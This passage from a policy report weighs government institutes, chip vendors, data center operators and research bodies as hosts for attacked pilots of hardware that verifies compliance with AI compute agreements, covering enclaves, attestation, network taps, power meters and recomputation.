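The British budget figure is derived from ABC News's estimate that CAISSI receives about an eighth as much. The gap is about to widen, because in October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is sixteen times CAISSI's yearly allocation, although the government may spread it over several years. The Institute for Progress prices rack-scale AI systems at over $3 million each, so CAISSI's whole budget would buy about three, with almost nothing left for staff.

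In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

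More money would not necessarily fund AI verification. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) includes duties to protect AI systems against tampering, data leakage and model extraction, which concern model security. Before relying on CAISSI, a funder should ask its lawyers to confirm in writing that a trial on data center hardware falls within its mandate.

### The enclave pilot with OpenMined and Anthropic

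UK AISI has taken part in one trial that comes closer to AI verification. In 2024 its staff joined Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, to test whether two organizations could evaluate a model together without revealing their secrets to each other. A company wants to protect its model weights, while an institute wants to protect its test questions because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, and because questions about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves.

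The partners used a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process. Anthropic and UK AISI each kept their material on their own servers and made a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fakes, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organizations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, and attestation let both organizations check that it contained exactly the software they had approved. The enclave then received the real material through an encrypted channel, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

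The design hid the weights from UK AISI, the questions from Anthropic, and both from Microsoft. The researcher could still see the model's full architecture. But the weights and questions were already public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were five rows of a biology dataset.

The partners therefore established only that approved code had run in an unaltered enclave and that the result had reached the right person. Nobody tried to break in or checked what Anthropic's other chips were doing.

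The most useful finding for a host is that human coordination took up most of the time. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the material, running the test and returning the result. The participants needed nearly 27 minutes for the rest, even with a public model and only five questions. Coordination would probably take far longer with real secrets and several legal departments. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock that a browser shows for a secure website. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) similarly argues that routine outside checks will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as better technology.

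Harack thinks the approach "could be applied at scale today", but OpenMined is more modest about what the 2024 trial proved. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, it concedes that the trial missed its central milestone because neither side had real secrets at stake. OpenMined had a newer success to advertise when it wrote this, and so a reason to play down the earlier trial, but the trial's use of GPT-2 supports its account.

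In the newer trial, evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. This is much better evidence that enclaves can protect commercial secrets. However, the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so they had to protect the questions and answers from Google even though it physically controlled the machines. Harack doubts that current enclaves would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

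OpenMined's method may also become available through CAISI, which signed a research agreement with the nonprofit in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Either institute would benefit mainly from practice in getting a company to agree on the code, the rules and who receives the answer. An attacked pilot needs the same agreement, plus physical access to servers, which OpenMined did not have to negotiate in its trials.

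### Milton's proposal for a British verification team

Milton wants UK AISI to set up a dedicated AI verification team. The team would begin by reviewing pilots other organizations are already building, a task that needs no outside grants. More ambitiously, its staff could try to disguise training and inference workloads. Milton also suggests early grant rounds for companies, nonprofits and universities, possibly shared with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government research funder. Joint experiments with companies and other governments would follow, with international ones in 2027.

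UK AISI works from offices near Parliament and would need somewhere to put the servers. Milton proposes Isambard, a national supercomputer in Bristol, and data centers in the AI Growth Zones, where the government offers faster planning and power connections. The Growth Zones may offer few sites, however, since Milton admits that Britain has been unable to build large data centers. Suppliers may be easier to find, because the UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, already invites responses from specialists in server hardware, confidential computing and verification.

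Milton cites as a precedent the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sites in 1988 and 1990, while it was helping to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets a country cover sensitive equipment during an inspection and lets inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter. An AI verification system combines similar ideas when it hides a company's data and recomputes a random selection of jobs.

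A British rehearsal for AI could follow the same pattern. One team would run a cluster containing something it really wanted to protect, and another would play foreign inspectors. The teams would learn which cables and logs reveal too much, and how long staff take to prepare for a visit. The exercise would need no foreign government's permission and could start soon. It would not show whether China would accept the method, because British inspectors would share the host's idea of what was reasonable.

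Milton acknowledges a commercial interest, describing the proposal as "talking our own book". Milton's example of a project that UK AISI could review first is an inference verification pilot that Milton's own company, Amodo, is building in Sheffield. Amodo also offers its hardware cluster for collaboration and could apply for the grants. The review would still be worth doing, because it is cheap and UK AISI would learn something even if the system failed. But UK AISI should choose the pilots through an open call and keep the builders from writing the test plan.

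The bigger weakness is that one team would develop verification technology, fund other builders, host the trials and attack the results. A team that has funded a system for a year has a reason to want it to pass. UK AISI could fund the builders or act as test authority, but should not do both in the same pilot.

Milton also presents AI verification as a source of diplomatic leverage and a new industry for Britain. The government has similar ambitions for AI in general, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists growing domestic AI firms alongside protection from threats. These are ordinary aims, but they might lead a foreign government to see a British institute as a way to sell a British product.

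### Attackers from a national cyber agency

Milton expects UK AISI to borrow expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. UK AISI already has close ties to GCHQ. Its website has listed Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director, and national security figures sit on its advisory board. CAISI could turn to the National Security Agency (NSA) in the same way.

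Few organizations would make a better red team than these agencies, which know how states tamper with hardware during delivery, hide transmitters and exploit unpublished flaws. The Institute for Progress, which proposes contests between AI companies and national institutes, doubts that contestants could match the attacks a leading state would mount against a real agreement.

The drawback is that an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret instead of reporting it to the builder for repair, and later use it to cheat or to spy on a data center abroad that has installed the same equipment. Outsiders could not tell which flaws the agency had kept secret. The Institute for Progress accepts that US government involvement in developing the technology might reduce foreign confidence in it, but considers speed more important than international support. That seems right for a bench prototype,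 where a flaw does little harm, but is much less convincing for a joint trial, which is supposed to win over the other side.

A funder can reduce the problem by hiring a second red team that has no connection with the agency. If the agency reports *a* flaws, the other team reports *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

*a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose the agency reports 12 flaws, the other team finds 10, and 6 are the same. The estimated total is 20, and the two teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher. Even if the estimate is off, a small overlap is a warning that either many flaws remain or someone has left some off the list.

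The agency's staff should also work at the agency's own premises, on duplicates of the equipment, and send their findings directly to the test authority. Foreign engineers would then not have to share a building with British or American intelligence officers. The agency's staff could not attempt attacks that depend on the layout of the real site, such as tampering with a particular cable tray, so the second team should attempt those.

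### Company goodwill and political control

Both institutes depend on companies for their main work. Milton counts it as a success that UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes UK AISI's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. If an institute published an embarrassing result about a company's data center, the company might delay giving it the next model, and the institute would understand that risk without an explicit threat.

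UK ministers also have a financial reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new government biosecurity laboratory, and the government is putting in £100 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is not part of UK AISI, but UK AISI works for the ministers who accepted this help.

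A pilot can limit the damage with its own contract, separate from any agreement on model testing. Before the attack starts, the prover would commit to the full period of access and to a publication date it can't change. If the first attacked pilot ran on rented servers, it wouldn't need a favor from an AI company, but its workloads would be less realistic.

Politics has disrupted CAISI much more than UK AISI. ABC News reports that the center's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next director resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

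Some people think being close to the president would help the center by bringing it prominence and money. The Institute for Progress had recommended a direct line from the center to a senior White House or cabinet official. That makes sense for an adviser, but in a test authority it would let political staff see results early and perhaps hold them back. The center also no longer publishes its own model tests, so it can't credibly promise to publish a failed pilot.

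CAISSI may also be slow. Its partnership with Scale AI began in February 2025, and the first resulting test appeared twenty months later, in October 2026. A pilot that took that long could finish after the servers under test had become outdated.

UK AISI is also close to its government. In September 2026 Jade Leung, until then its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). But the institute's budget is growing and it still communicates in public. In November, for example, its two directors posted an open letter to the prime minister on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

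UK AISI is therefore a reasonable test authority for a pilot in which testers attack the verification system and the audience is the British government or its allies, if it has not funded the builder and someone else supplies the building. CAISI could lend model testers and help bring in American companies, and the Institute for Progress proposes that it co-lead a verification consortium. But CAISI should not control the release of results until it has a permanent director and publishes its own reports again.

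### The international network and China

A joint result from several institutes might be easier to believe than one from a single government. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By September its ten initial members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. CSIS reports that they planned to coordinate research, share information and develop tests together. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

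The initial list leaves out China, although China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the UK's summit in November 2023. It also leaves out Russia, India, and some countries that matter because of their data centers. The Institute for Progress cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which is also not on the initial list. An agreement that covered only chips in the United States and China would miss computing like this.

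The members can still do useful work among themselves, such as agreeing on what "only inference" means, writing a common test plan and sending observers to each other's pilots. Singapore's institute already has experience with OpenMined's enclaves. But the members can't show that a rival would accept the outcome, because most of them are close partners of the United States. CSIS recommended the network to American policymakers as a way to extend US leadership in AI governance, which is unlikely to appeal to Beijing.

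The Institute for Progress proposes that the network work with non-member countries that have similar institutes, such as China, to align guidelines and verification techniques. It also wants the United States and China to use their direct talks on AI to discuss which verification technologies to use and whether a third party should do the checking. A foreign institute could find it hard to identify the right counterpart in China. The closest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together existing research organizations, so the foreign institute would need to know which of them could commit servers and staff, and who could authorize publication.

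Technical cooperation could begin without any visits. UK AISI and a Chinese institute could each run the same openly available model on their own servers, exchange hashes of the work, and recompute a random sample of each other's jobs. Different chips often produce slightly different numbers from the same calculation, so the teams would have to decide how large a mismatch counts as suspicious. Any later joint trial would need that threshold, and neither government would have to reveal a secret to set it.

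## Chip vendors and data center operators as hosts

An AI safety institute has to buy or borrow nearly everything a pilot runs on. Vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design the chips, and data center operators run the facilities that house most of them. Both know current AI hardware far better than a government body does, so they score well on technical depth. But they make their money from the companies that AI verification would check.

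### What only a vendor can supply

A funder can buy servers on the open market, but some things come only from the company that designed the chip, most importantly signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and an AI chip from a major vendor normally runs only firmware that the vendor has signed with a secret key. If a builder wants the chip itself to log its jobs, the vendor has to approve and sign the change.

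Vendors also hold unpublished documentation, for example on a chip's internal controllers and test ports. A red team can work out some of this, but may spend most of a short pilot doing so. Vendors run the online services that verifiers use to check whether a chip is genuine, and they have new chips months before anyone can buy them. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, so a system that works only on the previous generation may be out of date by the time governments want it.

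### One attestation from chip to verifier

The 2024 enclave trial with Anthropic depended on attestation from an Nvidia H100 chip. The process runs roughly like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and records hashes of the firmware and its settings.
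3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the prover can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip returns a report containing the random number and the hashes, signed with a key that traces back to the one from the factory.
5. The verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has cancelled any of them, and compares the hashes with a list that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

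The verifier relies on Nvidia at every step except the third. A vendor that had kept copies of the factory keys could produce a valid report for a chip that does not exist. A vendor could also sign a special version of the firmware and add its hashes to the approved list. Neither requires breaking cryptography, and the verifier would not detect either. No public evidence suggests that Nvidia has done these things, but attestation alone cannot rule them out.

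Even an honest attestation report from the chip identifies only the chip, its firmware and its security settings, and a pilot also needs to know what job is running. The customer's program runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, which usually comes from Intel or AMD and has its own attestation, so a full check depends on at least two vendors. The verifier must still work out whether the approved program is doing training or inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, because a prover may write code that obscures its purpose.

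Baker and colleagues still think that security features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. The Institute for Progress would also build on Nvidia's confidential computing, the product family that includes these protected areas and reports, but wants more robust versions. A pilot should therefore include attestation without depending on it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

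Nvidia's other relevant product is Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers show where their chips are. Installing the location software was optional at first, Wccftech reported. Nvidia made the wider service generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power) outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and its records are meant for audits by the US Commerce Department.

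The tool judges location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The general principle is simple. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the question, the chip can be at most

100 × *t* kilometers

away. A slow network makes a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer, provided that only the chip itself can sign the reply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

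That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what export control officials want to know. Knowing the country helps much less with verifying an AI agreement, because a declared data center and a hidden one could be in the same city, and a chip in the right place could still be running a forbidden job.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. The Commerce Department would have to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks. The draft allows facility inspections, written statements from companies, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

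The bill is not yet law, but on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law, although its text could still change.

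### The vendor's conflict of interest

A chip vendor that hosted a pilot would be testing its own product, and it could have a commercial reason to dislike either result. If the red team defeated Nvidia's confidential computing, it would hurt Nvidia's sales of that feature to banks, hospitals and AI companies. If the system worked well, governments might use it to limit what Nvidia's largest customers do with their chips.

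In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association also speaks for many other companies, but a funder who asked only the trade group whether a method was feasible could have dropped a workable one.

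Vendors also answer to their home governments. On 30 November, Nvidia called US national security a core priority and announced a new post, vice president for global intelligence, whose team of former government staff will deal with the intelligence community. This may be sensible for a company under pressure from Congress, but a Chinese verifier now seems much less likely to rely on Nvidia's keys.

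On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of backdoors (hidden ways to read data from a device or control it) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that building in a remote off switch would help hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had commercial motives, since China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

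American distrust runs in the opposite direction. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026), and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal", and Scott warned of a possible cover-up.

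Neither dispute shows that Nvidia would falsify an attestation, but the company cannot satisfy both governments, because each tracking function that reassures Washington gives Beijing another reason for suspicion. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's new measures as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. A Chinese official could fairly point out that Nvidia's location software was optional when introduced and became compulsory for some foreign customers within about a year. Nvidia is therefore a poor choice to serve as test authority for any pilot or to host a joint trial with China. AMD would face the same objection in Beijing, and Huawei would face it in Washington.

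### Why Nvidia results say little about Huawei clusters

Even a flawless pilot on Nvidia servers would not show whether the system works in a Chinese data center that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The attestation results would not transfer at all, because Huawei has its own keys and firmware. Earlier experiments separated training from inference by limiting the bandwidth between chips, but those limits depend on how a vendor connects its chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, links 384 chips with optical cables, while an Nvidia rack from the same period links 72 with copper. Engineers would have to measure the bandwidth limits and power readings again. They would also need Ascend servers for recomputation, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

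This gap is likely to grow. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200 chips there under license, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Another of the bills that Scott approved would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

The parts of a pilot most likely to carry over are the procedures for guarding equipment and publishing results, and a network tap on the building's outside cables, where traffic follows common internet standards. A funder who wants evidence about both countries should plan for a second set of servers from the start. An American builder would need legal advice before working on those servers, because the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using some Ascend chips could breach US export controls.

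### Add-on devices that reduce the vendor to a supplier

Builders can rely much less on vendors if they attach network taps and power meters to ordinary servers and check the declared jobs by recomputing them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a tap for the cables between a data center and the outside world. A device on the cable first overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers. If either side chose these numbers, it could hide a message in them, so both contribute. Each side commits to a secret number, *a* or *b*, before either reveals it. The device could then use

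*r* = (*a* + *b*) mod *N*,

where *N* is the size of the range. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose at random. The device then sends the verifier a hash of the packet's contents, and an optical splitter, which contains no software, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Each side can therefore check the traffic with its own computers.

Unlike attestation, the design avoids the problem of chip tampering. The paper cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip. A tap at the edge of the building only catches results as they leave, so a company could still train a forbidden model and keep it inside. The paper therefore also suggests taps between the servers.

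Power meters can help to find such work. Suppose the meters record a total energy use of *M*, and the declared jobs should have used *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. The unexplained energy is

*U* = *M* − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + …).

If a hall used 500 megawatt-hours in a month and its declared jobs account for 460, the verifier has to ask about the remaining 40, or 8%. Cooling and idle servers might explain it. But Baker and colleagues count estimating how much energy each job should have used among the unsolved research problems. A prover could also run its declared jobs inefficiently to hide spare capacity.

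| Method | Whom the verifier has to trust | What the vendor still supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip vendor | Keys, certificates and the list of approved firmware | Identifies the chip's software, not the job |
| Network taps | Its own engineers, and the guards around the cables | Technical details of the network equipment | A tap at the edge misses work that stays inside |
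| Power meters | The people who inspected the meters | Figures for normal energy use | Cannot identify a job |
| Recomputation | The people guarding the sealed computer | Servers of the same model | Honest runs can differ slightly |

The vendor has a role in every row, but in the last three the verifier can check much of what the vendor supplies. For instance, an engineer with a spare server could measure any error in Nvidia's energy figures. A sensible pilot would also collect attestations and compare them with the other evidence. If a chip's attestation looked normal but the readings from the meters and taps didn't match the declared work, the red team might have found something important.

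### What data center operators need

Data center operators can offer thousands of chips, paying customers, and technicians who replace failed parts at all hours, all of which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Some operators are landlords that may control only the building and its power supply, while cloud companies also control the servers. Google and Amazon run clouds, design their own AI chips and develop AI models, so they share the vendors' conflicts of interest and might also be provers. Before signing an agreement, a funder should find out who may open the racks and who may cut cables.

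Neoclouds have fewer interests of their own but depend heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia now asks them for customer lists before it allocates chips and can take chips back if a data center runs late, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A neocloud that hosted a pilot embarrassing to Nvidia might worry about its next chip delivery, even if nobody at Nvidia threatened it.

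Downtime is the operator's most immediate risk. A cloud company that promises a customer 99.9% availability can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Amodo estimates that erasing a GB200 unit's memory takes about that long, not counting its permanent storage, so one wipe could use up the whole allowance. The operator would have to move customers to spare servers first, and the funder would have to pay for those servers. Taps can also slow network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calls for handling millions of packets a second with as little delay as possible.

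Exposing customers' data could do more lasting damage. The proposed tap works best at a point where the data center has already decrypted incoming traffic, so customers' questions to a chatbot would pass through it in readable form. The operator would also have to store full records for as long as the agreement requires, which would make them an attractive target for thieves. The operator could instead leave the traffic encrypted and store the keys, so that a record becomes readable only when the verifier selects it. A first pilot would be easier to run on the operator's own internal jobs or on traffic from customers who have agreed in writing.

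Cost matters less in a pilot than operators might expect. Cankaya thinks that a finished system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. For two rack-scale systems at $3 million each, those limits would be $600,000 and $60,000. A pilot will almost certainly exceed the lower limit, which would barely pay for one engineer for a few months. The operator needs to know that the funder will cover the difference, and that joining the pilot does not commit it to buying the finished system.

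An operator will also insist on a right to disconnect the devices in an emergency. This is reasonable, but a prover could stage an emergency to hide a forbidden job. The test authority should therefore treat any period of disconnection as missing evidence, and the claim should fail for that period unless both sides agree on what happened.

A pilot that runs a Chinese company's workloads may also need a US license. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centers outside the United States need a license to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100 chips by the Commerce Department's usual measure. A trial on two racks would probably stay below the limit unless the operator already had large Chinese customers.

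With these protections, an operator can be a good host for an attacked pilot. It need not be neutral if the verifier holds the hashes and an outside body controls the results. It should not act as the test authority, because it may be the prover or may depend on the prover's business.

### Contract terms for vendor help

A vendor's help is most useful when the vendor cannot influence the result in return. The funder should put the following terms in a contract before any hardware arrives, including when the vendor donates it:

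- The vendor gives the builder and the red team the same documentation. Its confidentiality clause may protect chip designs, but not the pass-or-fail result.
- The test authority picks the servers at random from a larger delivery or buys some through an ordinary dealer, so that the vendor cannot prepare special units.
- The vendor lists every firmware version it has signed for that chip and leaves the firmware alone during the test. If it has to fix an urgent fault, the test authority records the change.
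- The test authority keeps its own copies of the certificates and approved hashes, so the pilot can continue if the vendor's online service goes down or changes its answers.
- The vendor waives any license terms that forbid taking the product apart and promises not to sue the red team.
- The vendor gets a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair a serious flaw before the technical details come out. The test authority publishes the overall result on the agreed date regardless.
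- The vendor has no part in writing the test plan or scoring the attacks, but may publish a reply beside the report.
- The vendor confirms in writing the chip deliveries it already owes the operator, which makes later punishment easier to notice.

Nvidia might refuse the clause on taking its products apart, because its trade secrets are worth far more to it than a pilot. The funder could then buy the servers itself and limit the trial to add-on devices. The funder would learn less about attestation, but Nvidia could no longer stop the work.

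## Universities, non-profits and public research institutes as hosts

Universities, nonprofits and public research institutes usually sell no AI chips and have no frontier model to protect, so they are less likely than a chip vendor or data center operator to lose business if a pilot produces an unwelcome result. Their staff also expect to publish what they find. But they own little modern AI hardware, few could keep out a foreign intelligence agency, and they cannot promise anything on a government's behalf.

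### Lucid's testbed at a European institute

The fullest live example is a European testbed that Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification equipment, announced in 2026. It sits inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for users in its own country, and the institute has agreed to let Lucid install equipment on machines in daily use. The project will last 18 months. It starts with two servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100 chips, on which Lucid Computing wants to check three kinds of claim:

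| Claim | Evidence | Announced target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the servers are | An identity built into the hardware | Detect any unauthorized move |
| What the servers are doing | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Estimate computing work from power use to within 10%; detect traffic above an approved limit |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from the processors | None specific to this claim |

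A small controller board in each server starts before the server itself. It checks the firmware of the other components, gives the server an identity that auditors can tie to a physical location, and signs the power readings. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic. Another computer in the cluster then compares all the evidence with the signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove one from the middle of the series without being noticed.

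Lucid's design, unlike Cankaya's, keeps no copy of the full traffic. This protects users' data but leaves nothing to recompute later, so Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately and have it attacked on its partners' clusters.

The 10% target would be loose at a larger scale. On 16 chips, 10% is the work of 1.6 chips. On 100,000 chips it could be the work of 10,000, which is enough for a serious training run. That would happen only if the estimates for all the servers were wrong in the same direction. If each of *n* similar servers had an independent error of 10%, the error in the total would be about

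10% / √*n*,

or less than 0.1% for 12,500 eight-chip servers. Two servers are too few to show which case applies.

A fourth target is to repair every flaw that the red team finds and rates as high or critical. Lucid could meet this target even if the red team defeated the system completely, as long as it made the repairs in time. The number of successful attacks will therefore be more informative than whether Lucid met its targets.

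Lucid considers separating the builder from the red team one of the project's key contributions, and that seems right. Under the institute's undisclosed test plan, the red team may use debugging ports, replace the memory chip that holds the firmware, or flood the system with data. Lucid repairs what the red team breaks. The publication rules, agreed beforehand, also cover negative results.

The institute is still host, operator and test authority at once. It has no obvious stake in Lucid's product, but it has some reason to prefer a mild attack, because an aggressive one could disrupt its users or expose weaknesses in its cluster. Lucid has not named the institute, so outsiders cannot check who appoints its director or funds its other work. Lucid also plans to release the publication rules with the results at the end of the project. Lodging a copy with an outside body before the first attack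 would let outsiders check whether the rules changed during the project.

Lucid states that its system is not fit for a treaty. It describes the system's technical limits, including the problems of scale and undeclared hardware that any attacked pilot faces. It predicts that the hardest parts of scaling up will be the number of devices and making sure that each is installed properly. The system can measure and limit leaks through side channels, such as timing and power use, but cannot eliminate them.

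No results appear to be public yet, and almost everything known about the testbed comes from its builder. So far the testbed shows that a public institute will accept demanding terms on paper. The evidence will be much stronger if the institute publishes a result unfavorable to Lucid.

### Amodo's pilot and the researchers at AViD

Amodo's pilot in Sheffield covers the recomputation that Lucid's first configuration leaves out. Amodo is combining network taps with DiFR, a method for checking inference by recomputation, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Even on identical chips, an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

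A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the verifier reruns a job with the same random numbers, nearly all the tokens should match if the prover was honest, and more should differ if the prover used a different model. Suppose 1% of tokens differ when the prover is honest and 5% when it has substituted another model. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect about 10 mismatches from an honest prover and 50 from a dishonest one. If the mismatches are independent, those counts would typically vary by only about 3 and 7, so a limit of 30 would separate the two cases well. A pilot has to measure the real percentages and find out whether a dishonest prover can bring them closer together.

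Amodo is building the Sheffield system on its own rack, which is fine for a prototype. Lucid, citing Amodo's review of the field, reports that nobody has started red-teaming recomputation and that work on securing the recomputation computer is not on track. Once the Sheffield system works, a university could install a copy and invite outsiders to attack it.

Two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop called Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, alongside a major computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) puts attendance at over 100. That is double the Institute for Progress's estimate of the size of the whole field, but the workshop also attracted people from neighboring subjects. Seven of the eleven speakers listed in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) had university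 affiliations. They included specialists in cryptography and in detecting tampering with chips, who would be hard to find elsewhere for a pilot.

Workshop participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. This looks feasible with current methods, and AI developers have their own reason to want it, since it would also reveal tampering by an employee. A university could test this on an openly available model without asking any company for secrets.

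Universities are also well suited to work on zero-knowledge proofs, because progress depends more on mathematicians than on a large data center. These proofs let a prover show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents. Historically, they have taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference being proved. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois told the workshop that this gap had been closing over the past two years, making real-time proofs for frontier models plausible in the coming years.

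The listed speakers all came from institutions in North America or Britain. The workshop was closed and off the record for the press, although the organizers later put the talks online. It brought together people who could build or attack a verification system, but it offers little evidence that China would accept one.

### The seismic stations of 1986

Scientists outside government have run verification projects between rivals. In early 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, wanted to place seismic stations around the Nevada nuclear test site to help expose secret tests. In *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History*, Cochran (2026) recalls realizing that nobody would fund a project that monitored only the United States. A colleague suggested monitoring both the United States and the Soviet Union.

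On 28 May 1986 NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (NRDC, 1986) estimates NRDC's first-year cost at $2.4 million. Private donors provided most of the American money, and *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) lists the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation among them. The Soviets built the stations on their own territory and staffed them around the clock.

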